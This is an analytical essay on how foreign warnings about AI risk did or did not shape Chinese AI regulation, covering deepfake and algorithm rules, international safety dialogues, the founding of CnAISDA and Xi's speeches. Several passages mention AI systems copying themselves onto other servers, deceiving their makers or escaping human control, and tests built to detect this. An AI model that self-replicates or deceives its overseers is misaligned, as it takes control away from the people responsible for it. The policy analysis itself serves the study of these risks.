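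The new name also hid the rule's foreign connection. "Deepfake" is an English coinage, and its Chinese translation, *shendu weizao*, would have clearly linked the rule to the American debate. The rule doesn't contain the word, which appears only in an accompanying article explaining why the CAC wrote the rule. Someone comparing the 2022 text with foreign writing would find no shared term and might conclude that the rule was purely Chinese. The same could happen with other foreign AI warnings, especially if a Chinese company dislikes the original wording.

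### A rule that began with a Chinese news app

The recommendation-algorithm rule had a domestic origin. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, also makes Jinri Toutiao, an app that uses an algorithm to choose news for each reader. By 2016 Toutiao was China's most popular news app. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. People's Daily soon replied, without naming the app, that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms.

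The criticism continued in September 2017, when the paper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days for spreading vulgar content, trapping readers in an "information cocoon" and infringing copyright. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The party did not need foreign warnings to see the danger, because since 1949 it had largely decided which news came first, and Toutiao had handed that choice to software that followed each reader's interests.

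Another Chinese scandal led to protections for workers. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu described how the algorithms of two food-delivery companies set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and sometimes died. The article caused a huge outcry, and the CAC's August 2021 draft required companies to protect workers when algorithms set their schedules and pay. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason for this requirement. Their account is stronger evidence than anything in the deepfake case, because they took part in the drafting.

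Even this clause has a distant link to foreign ideas. Renwu relied on Chinese sociologists who had spent years surveying delivery workers and who frequently cited American academics such as Nick Seaver, who developed the idea of "algorithms as culture". Seaver's work may have helped them describe what they saw. But the facts that angered people were about working conditions in China, and an official could have written the clause without ever hearing of Seaver.

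### New York's list of algorithms

The clearest case of a foreign idea reaching the CAC concerns the algorithm registry, which the same rule created. Companies must file information about any algorithm that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. While the CAC was consulting experts on the rule, one pointed to a directory that New York City had just created after the mayor ordered city agencies to disclose the algorithms they used in making decisions. One entry describes a model that assesses teachers by comparing their pupils' results with projections based on factors such as disability and economic disadvantage.

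The public part of a Chinese filing looks similar, with a short description of what the algorithm does and sometimes of its data. Sheehan says only that New York may have been an inspiration, and there are good domestic explanations. Liu Deliang, a Chinese legal scholar, had called for an algorithm registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Chinese authorities also keep registers of things as varied as building projects and the colours of cars, and the CAC had started one for blockchains in 2019, so the expert's example may only have made a familiar Chinese practice look modern.

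If the CAC did borrow from New York, it adapted a directory that lets citizens see what their government is doing into a registry that covers private companies and informs the state far more than the public. In its user manual, for instance, the CAC tells companies to list the open-source and self-built datasets they trained on. In 2023 regulators began withholding acceptance of generative AI filings until they were satisfied with the model, which made registration rather like licensing. A foreign proposal to make AI companies more open about dangerous models could change in the same way, giving officials more information but the public very little.

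### Did the foreign material make a difference?

These histories suggest that foreign analysis supplied concepts and examples after a domestic event had drawn officials' attention to an issue. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on one rule, and any of them could introduce a foreign example, as one did with New York's directory. The CAC's own officials probably needed the help, since the Wall Street Journal reported that they "displayed little understanding of the technical details" when they met ByteDance to discuss the registry.

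The text of the rules also suggests that Xi took no part in drafting them. Sheehan notes that they lack the uncompromising approach typical of Xi's interventions. He contrasts them with the crackdown on private tutoring, where Xi commented on a ministry's plans, and with the stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group, which Xi personally stopped. This evidence is indirect, and Xi could have seen a draft without anyone reporting it. His priorities mattered even if he wasn't involved, since his 2016 demand that official media serve the party helps explain why People's Daily reacted so sharply to Zhang Yiming.

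The order of events does not prove that foreign ideas changed anything. The CAC exists to control online content, so it would probably have regulated fake videos even if no Chinese journalist had cited DARPA. To show that the foreign material mattered, one would have to find a requirement that Chinese drafters were unlikely to think of themselves, and neither rule contains a convincing example.

There is better evidence that Chinese policy analysts wanted foreign help. Sheehan reports that they had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act while working on their own rules, but the Act progressed so slowly that they had to go ahead without it. They were looking for a working example of regulation rather than a warning about AI risk.

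### ChatGPT and the missing third paper

The trigger for the 2023 rule on generative AI came from abroad. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after Chinese officials signed the deep synthesis rule. The CAC decided that the deep synthesis rule was already inadequate and published a draft of the generative AI rule in April 2023. Officials were responding to what the chatbot could do and to the public excitement about it, without a scandal in China to prompt them.

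Sheehan promised a third paper tracing this rule in the same way, but by November 2026 it does not seem to have appeared. The selected works on his website, *About Matt*, include the second paper but not a third, and searches have not found one. Some of the material planned for it, on Tencent's change of vocabulary, went into the second paper.

The closest available account, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025), describes how the April draft required training data to meet a standard of "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" that no company could realistically meet. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The CAC issued a much softer version in July, after what the Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls a fast-tracked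 comment period. Singer and Sheehan credit Chinese experts and companies with the changes but do not trace individual clauses to foreign texts, so the foreign contribution to this rule remains largely unknown.

The case shows that a foreign development can start the process. But ChatGPT was a product that anyone could see working, and it made Chinese leaders anxious to catch up, so the regulator became more lenient. Singer and Sheehan argue that this is typical, because leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel weak. The deepfake and algorithm rules were written when leaders felt confident. Officials would have been less receptive to a foreign warning in early 2023, however good its argument.

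### Dangers that have not caused a scandal in China

Growing worries about jobs suggest that a local event can make a big difference. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking roughly a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks. In early 2024, they ranked AI's effect on jobs sixth. In a similar survey in early 2026, it ranked second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other risks. Catastrophic risk was also on the list, so it must have ranked well behind both. Sheehan stresses that the surveys are small and unscientific.

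Several of Sheehan's contacts separately gave him the same explanation for the change. In June 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan published a letter complaining that ride-hailing apps and Baidu's robotaxis were taking drivers' livelihoods. A couple of weeks later a robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument about machines stealing people's "rice bowls" spread across social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling, but could not confirm it. The accident and the angry posts seem to have done more than years of discussion to make officials take the threat to jobs seriously, although wider anxiety about work had made that reaction more likely.

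None of these accounts describes a Chinese scandal over loss of control like the ones behind the binding rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. Scientists such as Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen had warned about loss of control, but progress was slow and largely limited to scientific experts, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer and Sheehan. Foreign ideas on the subject have still had some effect. In early 2025, sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments very similar to those that companies from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The CAC's later safety framework also covers loss of control. Apparently an idea can get into voluntary pledges and official guidance without a Chinese scandal behind it.

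The people who would draft a binding rule may already be in place. In September 2023 the AIIA created a Safety and Security Governance Committee under Shi Lin, the CAICT director who had led the committee on deepfakes and algorithms. If a Chinese company's AI agent copied itself onto customers' servers and thousands of people complained online, journalists would look for an explanation and might find the Canadian engineer's post about her self-copying model. Shi Lin's committee could then ask companies for ways to detect the behaviour, and the CAC might eventually require companies to use them.

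For deepfakes, that sequence took almost four years, from the first viral video to the signed rule. The delay did limited damage because a fake video of an actress can be embarrassing or unfair, but it leaves regulators time to respond. Many foreign warnings about loss of control concern systems that people could not stop once they had escaped. A process that waits for a visible failure in China could start too late for those systems.

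## Dialogues, private meetings and the founding of China's AI safety association

Since 2023, a group of Chinese and foreign experts has tried to warn governments about loss of control over AI, so that officials act before a visible failure. They have used joint statements, closed meetings and a few conversations with senior officials. Most of what outsiders know about these efforts comes from people who took part or whose employers did, and who would naturally like to think that officials listened.

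### Statements and signatures

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that leading Chinese academics and business people were among those who signed. One was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that he also signed that year's open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful models. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, collected Chinese statements that suggest cooperation is possible, so its selection leans towards the encouraging ones.

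A signature shows that a Chinese scientist knew about a foreign warning and was willing to support it publicly, but it doesn't deliver the warning to an official.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) could carry warnings to officials, because some participants met officials afterwards. The founders were Yoshua Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre in California, gives the dialogues' first statement in English and Chinese. The signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" and that future systems might escape human control altogether. They called for AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets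 on safety, and for a global network of AI safety institutions. Days later, Britain and the United States announced the first two government institutes.

| Meeting | Main warnings and proposals | Contact with Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Compulsory registration of powerful models, and red lines that would trigger an immediate shutdown | None reported |
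| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks | Organisers report a meeting with senior officials |
| Venice, September 2024 | International emergency plans, safety guarantees from developers, and research on how to verify them | None reported |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Evidence that AI systems already undermine human control, and red lines that others can verify | Organisers report a meeting with senior officials |
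| London, April 2026 | AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks, including by people with little technical skill | None reported |

The Beijing statement covers the behaviour the Canadian engineer saw when her model copied itself to a second server. Huang Tiejun, co-author of the 2021 paper on strong AI, signed it, and so did the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research. If the engineer's post appeared today, several well-connected people in China would already have signed a Chinese text saying that nobody should build such a system.

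It is less certain what happened when the scientists met officials in Beijing. FAR.AI, the American non-profit that ran the dialogue's organising body, announced in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that officials had "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. The announcement names one businessman at the meeting, Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI, but no officials, so readers cannot tell whether the officials worked on AI. The description of their reaction comes from the organisers, and the officials might have sounded enthusiastic out of politeness, without planning to do anything.

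The list of Shanghai signatories is stronger evidence that foreign warnings can reach officials. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks from AI* lists Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, among them. Wei directs CAICT's AI institute, and both hold posts in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose committees have helped the CAC understand new technologies. Neither could approve a regulation, but both signed a warning that AI may deceive people and escape control, and some of their colleagues have helped draft rules.

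The London meeting dealt with a danger that governments accept more easily. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that people outside government with minimal technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. It also lists loss of control as a challenge to prepare for. Chinese police and security officials already see hackers as a threat, so Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who both signed, might find them more receptive to this statement than to the earlier ones.

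### The Bletchley summit

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister at China's science ministry (MOST), heard the warnings himself at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. He led a delegation of academics, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). China joined the United States, the European Union and more than two dozen other countries in signing a declaration that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

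Few officials stood between Wu and the party's top leaders. His minister also runs the office of the party's science commission, whose chairman sits on the Politburo Standing Committee. A vice-minister would be unlikely to commit China to an international text without approval, so officials in Beijing presumably read the declaration before he signed it. They may have treated it as a diplomatic document and looked mainly for commitments that China might regret. They could easily agree that catastrophe is possible, since the declaration did not oblige China to test or restrict any model.

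The rank of China's representative at a summit is a poor guide to its concern about catastrophic risk. Sheehan reports that Chinese leaders thought their invitation to Bletchley came at the last minute, whereas France invited them to its February 2025 summit early and at leader level. According to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, China sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to Paris as Xi's special envoy. Zhang far outranked Wu, although catastrophic risk was much less prominent in Paris than at Bletchley.

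Chinese experts also helped write one of the main foreign warnings that followed Bletchley, the International AI Safety Report, which Britain asked Bengio to lead. Zeng Yi joined its advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin became a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, worked on the text. If one of them later explains the report to a Chinese official, the official will hear partly foreign ideas from a Chinese contributor.

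### Four experts and their official ties

Four people appear again and again in these efforts, and each has a different connection to the party-state.

Andrew Yao has the greatest scientific prestige. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xi publicly praised his work in a letter in 2024. Xinhua called the letter a reply in its headline, so Yao had presumably written first. It is not known whether he mentioned AI risk, but the exchange shows that he can get a letter to Xi. He has also given his warnings inside China. At the opening of the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves and would be eliminated if they did nothing. Premier Li Qiang attended the conference and may have heard him.

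Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, has more experience of turning ideas into official texts. He advises the State Council, and he chaired the MOST committee that wrote in 2021 that humans should always control AI. He signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. He and Yao were both co-authors of a 2024 article in Science that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". The committee's text came two years before the first dialogue, so he did not need the foreign scientists to introduce him to the subject. They may have given him more detailed arguments and famous names to cite.

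Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. These are Track II dialogues, in which experts and former officials talk without government authority. According to its *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, held four such meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025. Such talks let a government hear a foreign proposal without having to respond to it. What Fu Ying or her staff tell the Foreign Ministry afterwards is not public.

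She also defends Chinese interests in these conversations. Bengio has warned that releasing the most powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe, and China specialises in openly released models. In a South China Morning Post article in February 2025, Fu Ying replied that open models may be easier to misuse but that their transparency makes problems easier to find. An official who learned about Bengio's argument from her would probably hear her reply too.

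Zeng Yi has been the most willing of the four to sign foreign warnings, and he belongs to the national committee on AI governance that MOST set up. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction and that people had not yet given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models. Much of his other work is directed abroad. In 2025, for example, he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University launched an international research network on AI governance, according to Beijing Normal University (2025).

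All four had access to officials before they joined the dialogues with foreigners. They are therefore well placed to carry a foreign warning from a conference to a ministry, but none seems to have described doing so. Foreign politicians sometimes hear from Chinese experts more directly than Chinese leaders appear to hear from foreign experts. In 2026, for example, US Senator Bernie Sanders discussed catastrophic risks with Chinese and American scholars, and Tsinghua University published an account of the discussion.

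### Private warnings to leaders

Elon Musk makes the boldest claim to have warned Chinese officials in person. He met several ministers in Beijing at the end of May 2023. That summer, in a live discussion on Twitter, he said he had told Chinese officials that a superintelligence built in China could displace the party as the country's ruler. He said he thought they had taken the point seriously. The argument was well chosen because it appealed to the party's interest in its survival, but searches have found no Chinese official who confirms his account. After the trip, Musk also said correctly that China would soon regulate AI, but this is not evidence of his influence because the CAC had already published its draft rule on generative AI in April.

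Stuart Russell's remark about Xi is weaker evidence still. In a CNN interview on 1 April 2023, Russell reportedly said that Xi had called AI an existential threat to humanity. He did not claim that Xi had told him this. The interview took place six months before the first of the dialogues, so he cannot have learned it from officials he met through them. No speech by Xi containing those words has turned up. Russell may have known of an unpublished remark, or he may have read too much into one of Xi's calls for AI to be *anquan*, which can mean "safe" or "secure".

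Xi met Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, in Beijing in July 2023. Kissinger spent much of his last few years writing about the dangers of AI, and that October he and the political scientist Graham Allison called for American and Chinese leaders to discuss how to limit them. He very likely raised the subject in China at some point, but no detailed first-hand account of what he told Xi about AI seems to be public, so it is unclear whether they discussed it at the July meeting.

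Geoffrey Hinton's visit to China in July 2025 is much better documented. Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, met the Shanghai party secretary, Chen Jining, on 24 July. Chen is a member of the Politburo and a former president of Tsinghua. Yao was there, as were Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, two Americans who had written a book about AI with Kissinger. Hinton later met Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

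Official accounts confirm both meetings but give few details of what Hinton said. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes Hinton and the other guests praising the city's progress and hoping for more cooperation, but mentions no specific danger. The account of the meeting with Long is more useful, since in it Hinton says that AI "poses multiple safety risks and must remain under human control". Concordia AI reasonably infers that he probably discussed loss of control with the officials, because he spoke about it so much in public that week. The meeting with Chen fell during the Shanghai dialogue, which Hinton and Yao attended, so it may be one of the meetings with "senior Chinese officials" that the organisers reported.

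Hinton therefore brought a foreign warning to a Politburo member in person, though Chen runs Shanghai and does not decide national AI policy. It is not known whether Chen passed anything on to his colleagues in Beijing.

### How CnAISDA came about

None of these meetings has a known result. The best-documented case of a foreign idea about AI safety leading to a Chinese institution is the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer and colleagues studied the founding for the Carnegie Endowment, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. Carnegie was partly involved itself, since its president had signed the Venice statement. Sheehan, also at Carnegie, later added what he had heard about the argument inside the government.

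The foreign model came from the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced AI. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of countries agreed to build a network of such institutes. China attended but was not part of that group.

The first public sign of interest in a Chinese institute came in June 2024, when the physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea on a panel at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference and several Chinese speakers responded warmly. In July the Third Plenum, a major party meeting, called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some people took as encouragement.

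The Biden administration was preparing to host the new network's first meeting that November. According to Sheehan, China did not want to be left out, and foreign experts told Chinese officials that the country would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Leading Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed the government to create one. The bureaucracy debated the idea through the late summer and autumn, and Sheehan was told that different parts of the government competed for control of the new body.

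Outsiders could see some of that competition. A group with a name similar to that of a national institute appeared in Shanghai in July, and Zeng's institute opened in Beijing in September. Websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute. In a speech at the United Nations that month, Zeng showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but in early November experts in Beijing were still saying that nobody had announced the official body. China was not among the international network's ten founding members when it met in San Francisco later that month, though individual Chinese experts joined some sessions.

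China's AI safety association, CnAISDA, is a coalition of eight members, including Tsinghua, Peking University, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This meant the government didn't have to choose between rival institutions. The name was also a compromise between priorities, because "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. CnAISDA's website was online by early February 2025, and the association made its public debut at an event during the Paris summit on 11 February.

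It is still unclear who approved the association. Fu Ying said it had government support. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under China's economic planning commission (NDRC), became the first official to confirm this publicly. His confirmation fits what Sheehan heard about the NDRC overseeing the association. NDRC oversight would also be a fairly natural outcome of a contest between ministries, since the leadership had apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate them on AI.

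### Fear of catastrophe or fear of exclusion

China may have created CnAISDA because officials had come to fear catastrophic risks, or because they wanted membership in a new international group. Each explanation accounts for some of the facts.

| What happened | Concern about catastrophe | Wish to be included |
|---|---|---|
| The government took up the idea when the international network was forming | Could be a coincidence | Fits well |
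| The association has no duty to test Chinese models | Fits poorly | Fits well |
| Its website launched only in English | Fits poorly | Fits well |
| Its founding text mentions "catastrophic or existential risks" | Fits well | Fits partly, since the text was for a foreign audience |
| It kept working after Washington lost interest in the network | Fits well | Fits partly, since China still wanted a role in AI diplomacy |

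The founding text exists in Chinese and English. Both versions refer to existential risk, so the drafters did not reserve the phrase for foreign readers. However, in English they proposed to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose such risks, while in Chinese they proposed only to give early warning of them. A regulator could enforce a threshold, which is a measurable limit, but not a general promise of warning. France and India had announced their own institutes the month before without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control, so China could have joined them without using such strong language.

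Different people probably had different reasons. Yao, Xue and Zeng had warned about extreme risks before anyone proposed a Chinese institute, and they gained an official platform for those warnings. The officials who approved it were probably more worried about being excluded. Singer and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about the government. Their conclusion is more convincing because their organisation takes part in these dialogues and would presumably prefer to report that the warnings had worked.

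The case resembles the 1984 campaign for an Antarctic research station, in which Chinese scientists used a treaty's voting rule to win support for a project they already wanted. Forty years later, AI experts could tell officials that China needed an institute to join the network. Officials could agree without believing that AI might escape human control. Foreigners helped by setting this condition for entry, which seems to have prompted the bureaucracy to act faster than any of the joint statements did.

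China may have been absent from San Francisco for other reasons. When CnAISDA appeared, DigiChina noted that the organisers might have preferred like-minded countries, or that Chinese officials might have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. If the organisers never meant to admit China, the foreign experts who said it needed an institute may have been too optimistic, though their advice still had an effect.

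### What the association has done since

CnAISDA began with no visible staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. By October 2025 the association still had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a commentary by the three researchers who wrote the Carnegie paper.

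Its main early activity was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, in which Hinton, Bengio and Yao took part. It was the conference's first main session on AI safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An executive vice-mayor of Shanghai and the NDRC's Huo both gave speeches, so at least two officials attended an event about dangers that foreign scientists had stressed for years.

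The session also produced a new version of the Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments. The AIIA had released the original in December 2024 with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The companies promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models and protect their data, much as international companies had in Seoul seven months earlier.

The 2025 version added a promise to take part in international discussions on safety. It also widened the commitment on advanced AI from safety research to preventing risks in "frontier fields", but did not specify the risks. It dropped references to AI agents and robots. Five more companies signed, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was absent from this second round, while Concordia AI found a website that added the new names to the original 17. Both may be right if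 the website kept the old list.

Companies have so far signed safety commitments more readily than they have complied with them. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed the international commitments from Seoul, which require a company to publish a plan for dealing with severe risks. By October 2025 none had fulfilled them, although many foreign companies had not fully complied either. CAICT has collected 43 examples of how companies carry out the Chinese version, but the descriptions are too general to show what any one company does. The commitments are good evidence that a foreign text can reach an industry body under ministry guidance and reappear in Chinese within months. But they are voluntary, so nobody senior had to decide that the danger justified slowing a company down.

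The association's members have done more than the association itself. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from AI, along with tests of 18 models. The risks include deception and self-replication, so the laboratory now has a method for studying the kind of behaviour that the Canadian engineer reported. It ran its tests with Inspect, software developed by Britain's AI institute. This is clear evidence of borrowing from abroad, whereas a shared phrase may be a coincidence. Engineers could adopt the software without asking a minister, which may be why it reached the laboratory so easily.

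In July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed evening meeting on testing and standards during the Shanghai conference. Yao opened it by listing three dangers: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and the erosion of human thinking. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that more than 70 people came, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and other countries, and science officials from foreign embassies. The account does not mention anyone from a Chinese ministry.

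## What leaders' speeches and official documents reveal

Nobody outside the party leadership knows what Xi Jinping reads about AI, but state media publish much of what he says about it. He gave AI's dangers a sentence or two in 2018 and a whole paragraph in 2025, and in 2026 he spoke of preventing loss of control. A foreign warning could have caused any of these changes, but so could a Chinese adviser or a speechwriter who copied an older official text. Comparing the texts helps distinguish these explanations.

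### Two lectures to the Politburo

The Politburo has held two study sessions devoted to AI, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. At a study session an invited expert lectures the party's top leaders, the leaders discuss the subject, and Xi gives a speech. Xinhua then publishes a readout, an official summary that consists mostly of Xi's remarks. Neither lecture on AI is public.

According to an anonymous analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, party staff choose the expert for these sessions and work with him on the lecture until it suits the leader's priorities. A professor who lectured in 2013 said the preparation took more than three months. There can be as many as three dress rehearsals for a meeting of about two hours. A lecturer who wanted to tell the Politburo about the Canadian engineer's self-copying model would therefore need the staff's approval several times. Even if the staff cut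 it, some people close to the leadership would have heard about it.

The long preparation also suggests that the Chinese company DeepSeek prompted the 2025 session. In January, three months before the April session, DeepSeek's models were impressing the world. If ChinaTalk is right that DeepSeek was the reason, the Politburo studied AI because of a Chinese success and discussed risk as part of that study.

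Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the 2018 lecture. He sat on a committee that advised the government on carrying out its 2017 AI plan, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), which translates and introduces the readout. He later co-wrote the 2021 paper on the dangers of strong AI, but the paper is a poor guide to what he told the Politburo because it came nearly three years after the lecture.

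Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured in 2025. He works on computer vision and pattern recognition and was once a chief scientist in the 863 Program, the state's advanced technology programme. AI Safety in China notes that he has rarely discussed large models in public. Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and has said that technology has sometimes caused disasters for humanity. He has also said that researchers should try to give machines self-awareness and emotions, a goal that would alarm many people who worry about loss of control.

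ChinaTalk concludes that Xi's chosen experts are more like Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton than like Yann LeCun, a French AI pioneer who thinks fears about AI's dangers are exaggerated. This seems to overstate the resemblance. Gao was still describing AGI as a distant possibility in 2024, and Zheng's warnings are the kind that almost any senior engineer might give. If the staff had wanted the Politburo to hear about extinction, they could have invited Andrew Yao, whom Xi had praised in a letter the year before, but they chose someone whose work is closer to cameras, robots and factories.

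### From 2018 to 2025

The table compares what four texts contain about risk, with *anquan* left untranslated.

| Text | How it describes the danger | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo readout, October 2018 | "Potential risks" | Analysis and prevention of risks, research on legal and ethical issues, and AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | No specific danger | Oversight systems for AI *anquan* |
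| Politburo readout, April 2025 | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" | Faster work on laws and ethical rules, and systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | "Inherent and secondary risks", and loss of control | The same kinds of systems, AI that is always under human control, and timely measures against loss of control |

In 2018 Xi's remarks on risk came at the end of a long paragraph about using AI in hospitals, schools, policing and other services. By 2025 they had their own paragraph. The session's official subject had also changed. Gao spoke in 2018 on the current state and trends of AI development, while Zheng's 2025 session was about the "development and supervision" of AI, according to the CSET translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

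Much of the 2025 paragraph repeats Xi's 2018 call for laws, ethical principles and AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. In 2025 he wanted the laws sooner, called the risks unprecedented, and added a call for monitoring, warning and response systems.

The 2025 readout uses "controllable" twice, in largely unrelated senses, so counting the word would be misleading. Xi asked for "autonomously controllable" chips and software, meaning that China should not depend on foreign suppliers. A few paragraphs later he asked for controllable AI, by which he may have meant that people should be able to stop it, or that the state should be able to govern it.

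The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 has only a short phrase on AI risk, a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety", as quoted in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*. The phrase has more authority than its length suggests, because the Central Committee adopted the decision as a programme for the whole party and state. It appears in a passage on public safety, near food, medicines and biosecurity, so *anquan* ("safety") probably meant more than keeping chatbot output politically acceptable.

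The Economist reported the following month that China's elite was arguing over how much to fear AI, and that the plenum was a sign Xi took the more worried scientists seriously. Such a debate would fit what Yao and others were saying in public that summer. But an official who feared deepfake fraud could have endorsed the plenum's phrase too, and we can't tell from a magazine's account of a private argument which side the drafters had listened to. Nine months later, ChinaTalk found little that had come of the phrase except CnAISDA.

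### The argument over the 2025 readout

DigiChina asked specialists what the April 2025 readout meant. Their answers differ most on whether the party was responding to foreign ideas about AI safety.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought the speech marked a real shift. He called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon. He also thought it showed that CnAISDA was gaining influence, and he believed Xi had taken the phrase "global public good" from foreign statements on AI safety.

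Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. She noted that the readout did not mention generative AI, large language models, agents or AGI, although some of these had transformed the field since 2018. The choice of Zheng did not suggest much interest in them either. She warned that a readout shows only a small part of the party's thinking, and said officials were clearly aware of recent developments, since they had been regulating generative AI.

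Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, both of Concordia AI, took a middle view. They agreed that the word "unprecedented" suggested more concern, and they found a full paragraph on safety unusual for a text from such a senior level. But they thought Xi was giving existing policy more prominence. Because he named no specific danger, they considered it plausible but unconfirmed that the session had covered the risks of the most advanced models.

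Older texts support Wagner and Zhou on several points. Wagner and Zhou mention two, the 2021 AI ethics guidelines and a national emergency plan revised in February 2025, which both refer to similar mechanisms for warning and response. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, also told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that countries should set up "effective risk warning and response mechanisms", according to MIRI. He wanted to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people could press a stop button.

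Even Xi's description of the risks resembled earlier official wording. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) refers to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". Eighteen months later Xi replaced "unpredictable" with "unprecedented". It is debatable which word is more alarming, because unpredictable risks are hard to prepare for.

Zhang Jun spoke three months before the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so those meetings can't have given him the idea. If foreign warnings influenced his speech, they probably reached him earlier. He could easily have known about the open letters that American organisations had published that spring, and Zeng Yi warned the Security Council about extinction at about the same time.

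Xi's language about warning and response could have come from ordinary emergency management. Officials monitor hazards, warn people and respond quickly when they deal with floods and epidemics. Someone asked to write a paragraph on AI risk could have adapted that approach without reading anything foreign. Xue Lan of Tsinghua has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. He also knows the foreign work on AI safety well, so he could have been a source for both the emergency management approach and foreign ideas about AI safety.

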